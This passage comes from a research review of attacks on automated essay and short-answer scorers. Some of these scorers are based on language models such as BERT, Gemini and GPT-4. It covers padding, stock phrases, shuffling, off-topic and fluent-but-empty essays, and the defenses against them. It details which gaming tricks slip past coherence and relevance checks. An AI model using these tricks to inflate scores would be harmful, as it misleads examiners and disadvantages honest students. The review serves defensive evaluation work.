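Here p(w) is the word's share of all words in the group's essays, and q(w) is its share in the new essay. Duplicating an essay's text doubles every word count and the total, so the shares and the distance stay the same. A student can't improve these three numbers by duplication, but might by borrowing the vocabulary of good essays. The extra numbers raised QWK on ASAP to 0.772. However, Jeon and Strube tested no gamed essays, and they added the numbers to the existing network, so duplication could still have raised the score through that network.

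### A scorer that penalizes repetition

Walsh and Ivan repeated the duplication test on their LLM-based scorer, which marks a situational judgment test from 1 to 5. They used 545 responses by 318 students to 30 questions. They report effects as Cohen's d, the average change in score divided by the spread of the scores. A d of 0.2 is conventionally considered small.

| Added text | Average words | Mean score | Cohen's d |
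|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 3.11 | |
| A copy of the response | 107 | 2.82 | −0.24 |
| A statement of the skill tested | 62 | 3.09 | −0.01 |
| The scenario in other words | 96 | 3.12 | 0.01 |
| One stock sentence | 66 | 3.28 | 0.16 |

Restating the scenario made responses 77% longer but did not change the average score, which is good evidence that length alone did not raise this scorer's scores.

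The stock sentence had a small effect on average, but it may help weak candidates more than the average suggests. Adding it reduced the standard deviation of the scores from 1.17 to 1.02, compared with 1.14 or 1.15 for the two additions that had no effect, so low scores must have risen more than high ones. Walsh and Ivan also drew responses about equally from every part of the scale, which probably made the spread of scores wider, and d therefore smaller, than in an ordinary group of students.

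They also paired responses with the wrong questions. The average score fell to 1.69 when the new question tested a different skill, but only to 2.38 when it tested the same one, with just 13% of those responses getting the lowest possible score. A memorized answer about teamwork, for example, could still score above the minimum on a teamwork question it didn't address.

Writing quality had little effect on the scores. Random errors in up to 30% of the characters barely changed the average score, and rewriting responses at reading levels from about third grade to beyond high school produced values of d only between −0.19 and 0.10. The designers intended this, but it would be a serious fault in a writing exam, so these results can't establish that an essay scorer is reliable.

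Both researchers work for Acuity Insights, the company that runs the test, and they chose which alterations to try on their own system. An outside tester with no stake in the result might have looked harder for a damaging alteration. The researchers did, however, report the one that worked, and they recommend further study of stock phrases.

### Opposite results from the same alteration

Doubling the text raised scores by 19% of the scale in Ravindran and Choi's test and lowered them by 7% in Walsh and Ivan's. Walsh and Ivan suggest that LLM-based scorers may overcome the old tendency to reward length. Comparing the two results can't establish that, because the tests also differed in what the scorer was meant to measure, how long the texts were and what human marks the scorer had learned from.

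Giving identical texts to several scorers allows a better comparison. Silveira, Barbosa and colleagues (2025) did this in *Investigating Universal Adversarial Attacks Against Transformers-Based Automatic Essay Scoring Systems*, using fabricated Portuguese essays scored on the 0–1000 scale of Brazil's national entrance exam. They fine-tuned a BERT model and Phi-3, a smaller language model, on marked essays, and gave a third scorer, Gemini 1.5 Flash, only instructions. They counted a score of 600 or more as a successful attack.

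| Fabricated essay (three of each kind) | BERT | Phi-3 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short list of words | 360–400 | 80–240 | 520–640 |
| The list repeated in four paragraphs | 440–480 | 400–440 | 280–400 |
| One sentence repeated 40 times | 640–680 | 240–320 | 0–160 |

More repetition raised BERT's marks and lowered Gemini's, while Phi-3 gave its highest mark to the version with an intermediate amount. In a further test, Gemini gave a passage resembling a conclusion 440 when it appeared once and 160 when it was repeated in seven paragraphs. A developer who tested Gemini only with repeated text would have judged it safe, yet it gave a passing 640 to a bare list of words. The texts are few and the models are now old, so the marks themselves matter less than the disagreement between scorers. A fixed-set result applies only to the scorer and alteration tested, since vulnerability to duplication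 did not carry over from one scorer to another and Gemini's resistance to it did not extend to the word list.

A new version of the same model may need its own test too. Mathew and colleagues found that Llama 4's scores agreed with human raters' scores less than earlier Llama models' did on the ASAP essays, but more on a set of essays by English learners. They measured agreement on honest essays, not resistance to gaming, but the finding gives little reason to assume that an upgrade preserves a scorer's other behavior.

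### Different questions and languages

The same grader design can be safe from gaming on one exam question and highly vulnerable on the next. Laarmann-Quante, Chandler and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilingual Dataset of Adversarial Attacks to Automatic Content Scoring Systems*, generated 468,000 gamed short answers in English, German, French and Spanish. They trained a separate grader for each question and each set of honest answers, using the same simple method, based on word and character strings and answer length. They counted any mark above zero as acceptance.

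Some of the gamed answers consisted of words drawn at random from the question. The gamed-acceptance rates for these were:

| Honest answers used for training | First question | Second question | Third question |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, school students | 1% | 24% | 76% |
| English, 300 of the students' answers per question | 5% | 85% | 100% |
| English, paid online workers | 0% | 4% | 54% |
| German | 0% | 67% | 52% |
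| French | 1% | 60% | 53% |
| Spanish | 39% | 75% | 72% |

The German grader accepted none of these answers on the first question but two-thirds of the same kind on the second, so a test using only the first question would have missed the weakness.

The graders' QWK on honest answers would not have shown how vulnerable they were to gaming. On the third question, the grader trained on 300 students' answers and the one trained on online workers' answers both had a QWK of 0.56 on honest answers, but the first accepted all of these gamed answers and the second accepted about half.

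Laarmann-Quante and colleagues suspected that the first automated grader had been trained on too few wrong answers. Only 14% of its training answers to the second question, and 17% to the third, scored zero. To check, they gave this English grader nonsense in German, French and Spanish, and it accepted nearly all of it on those two questions. The exact rates come from one simple and fairly weak method, and a modern grader might do much better. But a tester can find out only by trying several questions and checking how many failing answers the training data contains.

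### Searches, combinations and responses to a defense

Ravindran and Choi tried one ornate passage, which they call arbitrary, and Walsh and Ivan tried one stock sentence. Neither team searched for a more effective one, whereas a student or coach would keep trying after the first attempt.

A rough calculation shows how much an attacker could gain by searching for the best passage. Suppose ornate passages change a scorer's marks by −0.05 points on average, with an invented standard deviation of 0.2 between passages. A passage picked at random would probably do little, but the best of 20 would typically add about 0.3 points, and the best of 100 about 0.45. So even if one tested passage doesn't raise the score, an attacker with a practice tool could try a hundred more and might find one that does.

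Neither team combined alterations, although the procedure Higgins and colleagues patented allows it. Walsh and Ivan acknowledge that stock phrases need testing in combination. A candidate could add several, each describing a different desirable behavior, and Walsh and Ivan's experiment can't show whether the gains would add up or the scorer would start to discount the phrases.

Neither test included a defense. Ravindran and Choi note that simple preprocessing could detect duplicated text, but rerunning their test with such a check would not show whether it catches reworded copies like those that fooled e-rater in 2001.

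## Coherence models as a defense

A check for duplicated text will not find a shuffled essay, because the writer's own sentences are all intact and only their order is wrong. A scorer may also barely react to order, and Ravindran and Choi's transformer seemed not to react much when they rearranged whole spans of text. Coherence models are meant to catch such essays. Farag, Yannakoudakis and Briscoe built an early one for neural scorers, and their paper, *Neural Automated Essay Scoring and Coherence Modeling for Adversarially Crafted Input* (2018), describes it in enough detail to work out which essays it should catch and which it should miss.

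### From sentences to a flag

The coherence model starts with a recurrent network, which processes each sentence as a series of word vectors (lists of numbers). The network's state after the last word is the vector for the whole sentence.

The model then takes the sentences three at a time: 1 to 3, 2 to 4, and so on. An essay of 18 sentences therefore has 16 overlapping windows. For each window, the model joins the three sentence vectors and calculates a number between 0 and 1. It learns to give 1 to windows from essays in their original order and 0 to windows from shuffled essays. The essay's coherence score is the average:

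Coherence score = sum of the window scores ÷ number of windows

An earlier model multiplied the window scores instead of averaging them, so one window near 0 could give a whole text a low score. Averaging penalizes an honest writer less for one clumsy transition, but it also penalizes attackers less.

The second part of the system is an ordinary neural essay scorer, a recurrent network that averages its output over all the words. Farag and colleagues trained the two parts together as branches of one network that use the same word vectors. With all marks rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the training targets were:

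| Training text | Target essay score | Target coherence score |
|---|---|---|
| Honest essay | Human mark | Human mark |
| Shuffled essay | Human mark of the original | 0 |

An honest essay should thus get two similar scores, while a shuffled version of a good essay should get a high essay score and a low coherence score. The system flags an essay, and gives it a mark of zero, if:

Essay score − coherence score > threshold

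The threshold is the average gap between the two scores on a set of shuffled essays held back for tuning.

Farag and colleagues take a shortcut by using the human mark as the coherence target for honest essays, noting that overall marks tend to correlate highly with coherence. But this makes the coherence branch partly a second essay scorer, which can learn the same proxies for quality as the first.

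### Results on shuffled essays

The experiments used the 12,976 school essays in ASAP. Farag and colleagues selected 2,081 with high marks and shuffled the sentences of each in ten ways, which produced 20,810 gamed texts. They then measured how often the system ranked an original essay above a shuffled one.

Pairwise ranking accuracy (PRA) compares each original only with its own shuffled versions. Total pairwise ranking accuracy (TPRA) compares it with every shuffled essay in the test data. An invented example with two essays shows the difference:

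| | Score in original order | Scores of its shuffled versions |
|---|---|---|
| Essay 1 | 9 | 8 and 10 |
| Essay 2 | 6 | 5 and 5 |

Three of the four comparisons within an essay are correct, so PRA is 0.75. For TPRA, essay 1 scores higher than three of the four shuffled texts and essay 2 scores higher than two, so TPRA is 5/8, or 0.625. TPRA is closer to what an exam requires, because an examiner who receives a shuffled essay has no original to compare it with.

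The results, averaged over the eight exam questions, were:

| System | QWK on honest essays | PRA | TPRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay scorer alone | 0.739 | 0.430 | 0.473 |
| Coherence model alone | | 0.946 | 0.689 |
| Trained separately, outputs combined afterward | 0.719 | 0.614 | 0.567 |
| Trained jointly, with the flag | 0.724 | 0.770 | 0.777 |

The undefended scorer did slightly worse than chance at telling an essay from its shuffled versions. The defense raised PRA to 0.770 and lowered QWK by only 0.015, which was not statistically significant. The coherence model on its own was excellent at telling an essay from its own shuffled versions but much weaker at comparing different essays, often giving one student's unshuffled essay a lower coherence score than another student's shuffled one.

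Farag and colleagues do not report what share of the shuffled essays the system flagged, but the PRA of 0.770 limits how high it could be. A flagged essay gets zero, so its original almost always ranks higher. If the system had flagged more than about 77% of the shuffled essays, PRA would have been above 0.770, so at least 23% or so went unflagged. The unflagged share was probably nearer 40%. If the system flagged a share p and ranked the remaining pairs correctly 43% of the time, as the undefended scorer did, then p + 0.43 × (1 − p) = 0.77, so p is about 0.60.

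The false-flag rate was 0.382%, or roughly 50 of the 12,976 honest essays. That is low, but at that rate about 380 of every 100,000 honest candidates would get a zero. A version whose branches did not share word vectors flagged 1% of honest essays and tended to flag longer ones. The honest essays it flagged averaged 426 words, compared with 340 for those flagged by the main system.

A zero is also too harsh for an essay that really is shuffled, since the raters in Kabra and colleagues' survey took off only about a quarter of the score for shuffling. Farag and colleagues had no human marks for their shuffled essays, so they could measure whether the system ranked these essays lower but not whether it gave them the right mark.

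### Why zero marks spoiled the scorer

The designers wanted shuffled essays to get low marks, but when they tried setting the target essay score for these essays to zero as well, QWK on honest essays fell sharply to 0.449.

According to Farag and colleagues, this happened partly because so many zeros biased the scorer toward predicting zero. The bias may have arisen because the essay branch averages over words, which makes it hard to distinguish an essay from a shuffled version with the same words. The training data included four shuffled versions of each selected essay. If the original has a target of 1 and the shuffled versions have targets of 0, a scorer that cannot distinguish them minimizes squared error by predicting the average, 0.2, for all five. Only high-scoring essays had shuffled versions, so the best essays' scores would have fallen most, while weak essays would have kept their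 scores.

Zero targets also disable the flag. When both branches have the same targets, their scores are nearly equal even on shuffled essays, leaving no gap to measure.

### Everything depends on the coherence branch

Keeping the original mark avoids this problem, but the essay branch then trains on thousands of shuffled essays with unreduced marks, which teaches it to ignore sentence order. Farag and colleagues intended this because it forces the network to rely on the coherence branch for detection. But if a text gets past the coherence branch, the essay branch will not catch it.

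The choice of threshold lets some texts past even when the coherence branch works fairly well. An average usually has cases on both sides of it, so some of the shuffled essays used to set the threshold will fall below it. In this invented example, the first five essays are shuffled and the sixth is fluent, orderly and nearly empty of content:

| Essay | Essay score | Coherence score | Gap | Flagged? |
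|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled A | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.85 | Yes |
| Shuffled B | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.75 | Yes |
| Shuffled C | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.70 | Yes |
| Shuffled D | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.45 | No |
| Shuffled E | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.25 | No |
| Fluent but empty | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.05 | No |

The five shuffled essays have an average gap of 0.60, which becomes the threshold. Essays D and E fall below it and keep their high marks. A developer could catch them by lowering the threshold to 0.20, at the risk of flagging more honest essays.

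No adjustment would catch the empty sixth essay without also flagging a large share of the honest candidates. The threshold would have to be below 0.05, and good honest essays also have gaps close to zero because their two training targets are identical.

A candidate who strings together memorized passages would get a much higher coherence score from this model than one who shuffles every sentence. An essay made up of four unrelated passages of five sentences each has 18 windows, and each of the three joins between passages falls inside two of them. Even if those six windows score 0, the other twelve can score 1, which gives a coherence score of 0.67. If the essay score is 0.85, the gap is 0.18, well below the threshold in the example.

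Repeating a whole text creates even fewer bad joins. Three copies of an 18-sentence essay have 52 windows, and only four of them cross from one copy to the next. The coherence branch would therefore have little basis for penalizing repetition, the trick that worked best against e-rater in 2001. This essay branch might not reward repetition either, because averaging over words removes much of the effect of length. But a developer who added the same defense to a scorer that rewards length would still need a duplicate check.

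### What a model learns from shuffled text

Experiments on other kinds of writing support the worry about orderly pieces. In *Can Transformer Models Measure Coherence In Text?*, Laban, Dai and colleagues (2021) shuffled news articles, legislation and Reddit stories in blocks of one to five sentences, keeping the order within each block. They used GPT-2, a language model that had never trained on shuffled text, to calculate the probability of the original and shuffled versions, and classified the less probable version as the shuffled one.

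| Text and judge | Single sentences | Blocks of five |
|---|---|---|
| News, human readers | 97.5% | 94.0% |
| News, GPT-2 | 95.3% | 85.3% |
| Legislation, GPT-2 | 98.7% | 94.5% |
| Reddit stories, GPT-2 | 89.5% | 53.8% |

People remained accurate but needed about 40% more time on the larger blocks. GPT-2's accuracy fell almost to chance on the Reddit stories, which are probably the closest of the three to a school student's narrative.

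Laban and colleagues also trained a transformer directly on shuffled news, and it reached 97.8% accuracy within ten minutes. They thought the model had most likely learned to recognize signs of shuffling, which is only one way for a text to be incoherent. In *Analyzing Neural Discourse Coherence Models*, Farag, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) likewise suggested that high accuracy may mean the shuffling task is solved, and they built harder tests. In one, a random sentence replaces the second sentence of a pair.

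Coherence models that are good at spotting shuffled text can do badly on other coherence tasks. In *Rethinking Self-Supervision Objectives for Generalizable Coherence Modeling*, Jwalapuram, Joty and Lin (2021) trained several models on shuffled news and then tested them on other pairs of texts, where guessing would be right half the time. A leading earlier model scored 94% on shuffled articles, but 46% at picking the more coherent of two machine-written summaries and 49% at picking the plausible ending of a short story. Their own model, trained on many more shuffled versions and on the ones that were hardest for it, scored 67% on the summaries and 75% on the story endings. It scored 99% on shuffled articles, so that score was still a poor guide to its performance on the other tasks.

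None of these studies tested Farag and colleagues' system, but they make it risky to assume that a PRA of 0.770 on random shuffles would hold for the kinds of incoherence that candidates produce.

### Orderly essays with little content

Farag and colleagues measured the system's performance on random shuffles of essays that had earned high marks. They did not test it on orderly essays with little content, but its design strongly suggests that it would miss them, because the flag depends on a gap between the two scores and nothing about such an essay should lower its coherence score. There appears to be no published test of this defense on essays written by a language model or by people who knew how the defense worked.

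In the closest measurement, Jwalapuram and colleagues generated short continuations of story prompts with four language models, including GPT-3, and asked people which of two continuations was more coherent. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, people agreed with one another at 0.84, while the best coherence model agreed with them at 0.47. Coherence models trained on shuffled text were thus unreliable on machine-written text even when they had to assess only coherence, not argument or evidence.

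Even a perfect coherence model would still miss much AI-written text. *Joint Modeling of Entities and Discourse Relations for Coherence Assessment* (Liu and Strube, 2025) uses a collection of stories by GPT-3, an older language model, that human readers rated for coherence from 1 to 5. More than half received the top rating, so a model that matched those readers exactly would let most such texts through.

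Marking schemes for human raters separate the two qualities in the same way. *Context is Enough* (2025) includes the cohesion scale for ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by English learners. The top level requires well-controlled organization, varied linking words and an appropriate overlap of ideas, but not evidence or a convincing argument. A rater could therefore correctly give full marks for cohesion to an essay with no substance, but a scorer would be wrong to treat those marks as a guarantee of the other qualities being assessed.

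### Adding a check for relevance

A coherent essay may also answer the wrong question. *Automated Essay Scoring based on Two-Stage Learning* (Liu, Xu and Zhu, 2019) adds a defense against this. The system first uses recurrent networks to calculate three scores, one for overall quality, one for coherence and one for relevance to the exam question. The relevance network takes the sentences of the question followed by those of the essay as input. It is trained to output the human mark if the essay was written for that question and zero if it was written for another.

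In the second stage, a set of decision trees computes the final mark from the three scores and features such as essay length, vocabulary size and the number of grammar errors. The system has no separate flag, so the trees have to learn from examples how much a low coherence or relevance score should reduce the mark.

Liu and colleagues tested the system on ASAP with as many gamed essays as honest ones, counting zero as the correct mark for every gamed essay. The QWK values were:

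| Gamed essays in the test | Quality score alone | Hand-built features alone | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 0.119 | 0.128 | 0.651 |
| From another question | 0.169 | 0.178 | 0.883 |
| Both kinds | 0.160 | 0.060 | 0.709 |

The improvement over the undefended scorers is large. Off-topic essays were much easier to catch than shuffled ones, and the relevance network needed 3 passes through its training data, compared with 120 for the coherence network. More than 82% of the gamed essays in a plot of the results scored below a fifth of the scale, so up to 18% scored higher, although all of them were supposed to get zero.

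The off-topic essays did not improve the system's marking, although these values are higher than its QWK of 0.773 on honest essays. Adding many essays with an easy, extreme mark raises QWK by itself. In the first section's example of five honest essays, QWK was 0.86. Adding five off-topic essays that both the raters and the machine mark 0 raises it to 0.97, even though the machine marks the honest essays as before.

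The 0.773 is also limited because Liu and colleagues removed the coherence and relevance scores before measuring it, reasoning that the original data contained no gamed essays. A scorer in real use has to keep those scores, because nobody knows in advance which essays are honest. Farag and colleagues report how much their defense worsened the scoring of honest essays, but the equivalent effect of Liu and colleagues' defense is unknown.

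The relevance score does block one real strategy, memorizing a good essay and submitting it whatever the question. However, the test used an easy version of that strategy, because the ASAP questions cover very different topics. One asks about censorship in libraries and another asks for a story about patience. A memorized essay on a neighboring topic, or one with a few sentences adapted to the question, would be harder to catch. A content-poor essay written for the right question should pass both checks, since it is relevant and orderly. It lacks a developed argument, but neither of the added scores has a training target that isolates argument development.

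This BERT-based scorer gave BABEL essays close to top marks in Kabra and colleagues' later test. Such nonsense would be a natural target for both added scores. Kabra and colleagues describe the full system but do not say whether they kept the two scores switched on when they ran it, so their result is clearer evidence of a weakness in the scorer than in the defense.

### Coherence features and newer models

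Another option is to build a coherence measure into the scorer instead of adding a separate score. *SkipFlow* (2017) describes a recurrent network that compares its internal states at different points in an essay and uses their similarity as a sign of how well the text flows. This network gave BABEL essays the lowest marks in Kabra and colleagues' comparison.

Other tests of the same design are less encouraging. Singla and colleagues shuffled the sentences of ASAP essays and found that SkipFlow's scores changed by about 10%, more than those of the two other scorers they tested. But almost half of the scores that changed went up, so the network responded to sentence order without having learned which order was better. Its scores for BABEL essays also varied. In Kabra and colleagues' test, SkipFlow gave BABEL essays on the patience question an average of 12.1 out of 30, but *My Teacher Thinks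 The World Is Flat!* (2020) includes one on the same question that SkipFlow gave 22. The network may have been trained differently in the two studies. Even so, a low average is weak protection, because a candidate needs only one essay that works.

Coherence models have improved since then, but the improvements concern honest writing. Liu and Strube's model links sentences that mention the same things or are joined by a relation such as cause or contrast. It assigned 78.66% of TOEFL essays to the correct one of three score levels. The most useful gain for a defense was on weak essays. For one exam question, the version with both kinds of links identified 81% of the low-scoring essays, compared with 67% for a version without links. However, a fluent, empty essay can repeat its main nouns and connect its sentences as well as a good one, and Liu and Strube did not test any gamed essays.

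*The Order Matters* (2026) comes closer to judging content. It trains a language model on five parts of an argument in turn, from the opening through the claims and evidence to the conclusion, to predict how effective each part is. A scorer that judged evidence accurately could in principle penalize an essay that had none. The paper reports only accuracy and a related measure, both on honest student essays from PERSUADE 2.0.

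Language models' internal activity provides some evidence that coherence and argument are distinct. Huang and colleagues, using damaged essays that two trained raters had checked, compared how different kinds of damage changed a model's internal activity. On a scale where 1 means the same change and 0 means unrelated changes, damage to cohesion and damage to the relevance of the arguments had a similarity of 0.08. A text's cohesion would therefore be a poor guide to whether its arguments are relevant. However, the damaged essays were not attempts at gaming, and a model with distinct internal signals may not use them separately in its final mark.

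## Training scorers on gamed answers

A coherence model looks for one fault that its designers chose in advance. Adversarial training can in principle work against any trick that developers are able to imitate. It has five steps:

1. Generate gamed texts, usually with a program.
2. Label each one with the mark it deserves.
3. Mix them with honest texts that people have marked.
4. Retrain the scorer on the mixture.
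5. Test the retrained scorer on new gamed texts, and on honest texts to check that it still marks them properly.

Gamed answers are harder to label for an essay scorer than for a short-answer grader, because nonsense in a short answer deserves zero while a padded or shuffled essay usually deserves some credit. Training one version of Farag and colleagues' scorer to give shuffled essays zero, for example, made it perform badly even on honest essays.

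Training on gamed answers can also make a grader harsher on honest ones. Suppose a question has 1,700 honest training answers, 340 of which earned zero. Adding 1,000 gamed answers labeled zero raises the share of zeros from 20% to about 50%, and a grader trained on that mixture will lean toward zero whenever an answer is doubtful. The extra zeros may also explain some of the benefit of training on gamed answers. Laarmann-Quante and colleagues suspected that their grader accepted nonsense because its training data contained so few failing answers. Researchers could check this by adding 1,000 ordinary wrong answers instead and comparing the results, but neither of the short-answer studies below reports doing so.

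The meaning of a good result on the final test depends mostly on where the gamed texts come from. If the same program made the training and test texts, the result shows that the scorer recognizes that program's output. Doing well on a family of tricks that the developers kept out of training shows that the protection extends to at least one other family.

### Random letters that earned marks

Ding, Riordan and colleagues (2020), in *Don’t take “nswvtnvakgxpm” for an answer*, ran an early test of this defense on ten short-answer questions in science and English. They generated 25,000 worthless answers, 1,000 by each of 25 methods. The crudest were random letters and words. Others were strings of fragments, each one to five letters or words long, taken from general text or from students' answers. The rest were lists of nouns related to the question, correct answers with their words scrambled,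 and text generated by GPT-2.

The researchers tried these answers on two graders. One was a standard classifier that used answer length and counts of short strings of letters and words. The other was a recurrent neural network. Any mark above zero counted as acceptance.

| | Counting grader | Neural grader |
|---|---|---|
| QWK on honest answers | 0.673 | 0.771 |
| Gamed answers rejected | 77% | 53% |
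| Gamed-acceptance rate | 23% | 47% |

The neural grader graded honest answers better than the other grader did, but it accepted twice as many worthless ones. Both graders accepted more answers built from students' own vocabulary than answers built from general text.

On one chemistry question, the counting grader accepted more than 90% of the answers made of random letters. It had learned to reward letter pairs that occur in words typical of correct answers, and some of those pairs also appeared in the random answers. Developers include letter strings because a misspelled word still shares most of them with the correct spelling, but this tolerance for misspelling also let the random answers through.

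The counting grader was most vulnerable to scrambled correct answers, accepting up to 60% of them. No human graded these answers, and a teacher grading only for content might give some credit to a jumble containing all the right terms, so the true error rate is probably a little lower than the acceptance rate.

### What each countermeasure cost

Ding and colleagues first gave the counting grader information about grammar. Counts of grammatical links between words, such as an adjective modifying a noun, raised the rejection rate by less than two percentage points. Counts of part-of-speech sequences did not help and made the grader worse at rejecting answers built from general text.

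Removing information from the grader's input worked much better. Without letter strings and single words, the grader could use only sequences of two to five words and the answer's length. It rejected every gamed answer in most categories and accepted fewer than 40% of those made from word sequences, but it also rejected correct answers with many spelling mistakes. For the neural grader, removing the letter-level input raised rejection of letter fragments and random words by about 15%, but the grader remained vulnerable to most of the other attacks.

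Adversarial training gave the best balance between rejecting gamed answers and preserving QWK on honest ones. The researchers added 1,000 gamed answers, generated by one method at a time, to the counting grader's training data and tested each retrained grader against every kind of gamed answer. Scrambled correct answers worked best, improving average rejection across the whole collection and lowering QWK on honest answers less than the other countermeasures did.

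Scrambled answers probably helped so widely because they contain the same words as correct answers but are labeled zero. A classifier trained on both can't separate them by single words, so it has to give more weight to word sequences. The researchers achieved a similar effect by deleting the single-word counts. If this explanation is right, training on scrambled answers should protect less well against text with intact phrases, such as those a student has copied or memorized.

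Ding and colleagues concluded that the retrained grader was still vulnerable. They left further countermeasures for neural graders to later work, so their adversarial training results apply only to the grader that was harder to fool before retraining.

They also tried filters to catch gamed answers before grading and pass them to a teacher. The first flagged answers with too many words missing from a dictionary. It caught much of the nonsense but also flagged about 3.6% of the honest test answers, or roughly 190 of 5,224. It could not catch scrambled correct answers or GPT-2's prose, since both consist of real words. A second filter estimated each word's probability from its frequency in the training answers. A single word that never appeared there had a probability of zero, which was enough to flag the whole answer. This filter caught more of the gamed answers but flagged more than half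 of the honest ones.

### Three strategies against a medical exam

Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues retrained ACTA, a much more accurate grader, and measured its performance separately on familiar and unfamiliar strategies. ACTA marks short answers to questions that describe a patient and ask for something such as the most likely diagnosis. Six of the seven researchers work for the National Board of Medical Examiners, an American testing organization.

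ACTA uses a transformer to convert each answer to a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar lists. It then finds the human-marked answer closest to the new one and copies its mark if the two are similar enough. Suppose the correct diagnosis is disease A, and an unsure student writes both A and B, which is incorrect under the exam's rules. If the closest marked answer is just "A", ACTA copies its mark and wrongly gives credit. If developers then add an answer naming A and C to the training data, marked incorrect, the student's answer is closer to that one, so ACTA marks it incorrect.

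The study used 71 questions and 36,735 answers from 24,235 students at medical schools in the United States and Canada. On honest answers, ACTA had an F1 of 0.9845 out of a possible 1. F1 combines the share of accepted answers that are correct with the share of correct answers that the grader accepts.

The researchers simulated three strategies for a student who doesn't know the answer: copying words from the description of the patient, summarizing the description (ChatGPT wrote the summaries), and listing the correct answer together with plausible wrong ones. In one experiment, ACTA trained on 70% of the gamed answers from every strategy and faced the remaining 30%. In the other, it trained on two strategies and faced the third. The gamed-acceptance rates were:

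| Strategy | Simulated answers | Before retraining | Strategy in training | Strategy held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied words | 14,657 | 6.1% | 1.7% | 6.7% |
| Summary | 573 | 18.9% | 3.6% | 4.0% |
| Several answers | 584 | 43.5% | 4.1% | 6.7% |

Retraining worked well against familiar strategies. Among unfamiliar ones, it worked against summaries and lists of several answers but not against copying words, where the acceptance rate rose slightly, from 6.1% to 6.7%.

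One possible reason is the amount of training data. ACTA trained on only 1,157 gamed answers when copied words were held out, compared with more than 15,000 when either of the other strategies was held out. The experiment can't separate the effect of having fewer examples from that of having different ones.

The figures reported by Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues don't support another of their conclusions, that training on a strong strategy protects against weaker ones better than the reverse. Training that included the strongest strategy, listing several answers, brought no improvement against copied words. Training on the two weaker strategies cut the acceptance of lists by 85%, the largest reduction in the held-out experiment.

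The large reduction for lists may be partly due to the grader learning to reject long answers, since copied words, summaries and lists are all likely to be longer than an ordinary diagnosis. Testing the grader on long, correct, honest answers would show whether it rejects them for their length.

Small differences in the table are not reliable. The 3.6% for summaries is about six accepted answers out of 172, so it is not meaningfully different from the 4.0% in the next column. Rates were also rather different in an earlier study of similar strategies, *The vulnerability of AI-based scoring systems to gaming strategies* (Baldwin, Yaneva and colleagues, 2025), which tested six strategies on a grader that also works by similarity. Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues report that in that study, copying from the question or summarizing it succeeded 6% to 16% of the time, and listing several answers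 succeeded 57% of the time.

### Whether gaming still pays

Whether a student benefits from listing several answers also depends on the acceptance rates. Before retraining, a list that included the correct diagnosis earned credit 43.5% of the time, so a student torn between two equally likely diagnoses would do better to pick one and be right 50% of the time. With three, a guess would be right only 33% of the time, and listing them all would be better if the acceptance rate is the same for lists of any length. After retraining, a list that includes the correct diagnosis earns credit 4.1% of the time, or 6.7% if the grader had never trained on lists, and almost any informed guess is better. Retraining therefore removes most of the incentive to keep listing answers in the same way. However, a student with no idea of the diagnosis loses nothing by copying words from the question.

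The cost to honest students appears to be small but isn't precisely known. Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues give F1 after the held-out training only as 0.98, and a rounded 0.98 could be anything from 0.975 to 0.985. The number of errors relative to correct acceptances follows from F1:

(wrong acceptances + wrong rejections) ÷ (2 × correct acceptances) = 1 ÷ F1 − 1

The result is 0.0157 at the original F1 of 0.9845 and 0.0256 at 0.975, so errors could have risen by about 60% without changing the rounded F1.

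### Combining graders, and a language model as a check

The researchers also retrained four versions of the grader based on transformers already trained on medical or scientific text. They combined these versions with ACTA either by majority vote or by ridge regression, which fits a weight for each grader while keeping the weights small.

| Strategy | Majority vote, in training | Majority vote, held out | Ridge regression, in training | Ridge regression, held out |
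|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied words | 1.5% | 5.3% | 1.4% | 4.0% |
| Summary | 2.9% | 3.3% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Several answers | 3.5% | 7.6% | 3.5% | 6.8% |

The combinations helped most with copied words, the strategy for which ACTA's held-out training had failed. But neither combination beat ACTA's 6.7% for lists of several answers when that strategy was held out. The study compares every combination with the original ACTA rather than with a combination of graders trained without gamed answers. Some of the improvement on copied words may therefore come from using several graders, not from adversarial training.

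GPT-4, which received no training on gamed answers, had a different weakness. It accepted 11% of the answers made of copied words, 3% of the summaries and 1% of the lists. Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues tried three sets of instructions and reported the results from the best one. They tested only 100 answers of each kind, so the true rate for lists could be several times higher than 1%. GPT-4's accuracy on honest answers was 93%.

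GPT-4's explanations show how copied words earned credit. In some cases, the model inferred the diagnosis from the question and credited the student with it, although the answer contained nothing correct. The best instructions were the ones that included the question but no sample correct answer, so the model had to infer the diagnosis itself.

*Gaming the Answer Matcher* (2026) tested language models that compare an answer with a reference answer, and found that vague responses listing several options did not fool them.

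GPT-4 did better than the retrained ACTA on lists, but an attacker who knew which grader was in use would choose the strategy that worked best against it. The success rate would then be 43.5% against the original ACTA, 11% against GPT-4 and 4.1% against ACTA retrained on all three strategies. On this comparison, the retrained grader is the safest of the three if attackers have only these three strategies.

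### Why a held-out strategy is not an adaptive attack

Holding a strategy out of training simulates a trick that developers failed to foresee. This is a harder test than showing the grader new examples of a trick it has trained on. For copied words, a developer who had run only the easier test would have reported a drop from 6.1% to 1.7% and had no reason to suspect that the protection depended on training with examples of that trick.

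But the held-out strategies were not adaptive attacks. The researchers took all three from earlier work by Baldwin and colleagues and simulated the answers before retraining ACTA. Nobody then looked at which answers the retrained grader still accepted and wrote new ones like them, which is where a coach would start. A student could vary the number of answers in a list, vary how they are joined, or combine a list with a summary. The study did not measure these variations separately.

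An average acceptance rate may also hide a much larger weakness. The 4.1% for lists could mean that a list has about a 4% chance of being accepted on every question, or that lists are almost always accepted on three of the 71 questions and never on the rest. An attacker who found the second pattern could use lists only where they work. Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues don't give rates for individual questions, but they plot the answers to two questions by similarity. The gamed answers overlap heavily with the correct ones on one question and are separate from them on the other.

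A student who sees only a final score would probably not find such a pattern, but a coach with many students' results might. Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated answers may not reflect what real students do, and that the grader may have overfitted to the patterns it trained on.

### Whether protection carries over to other attacks

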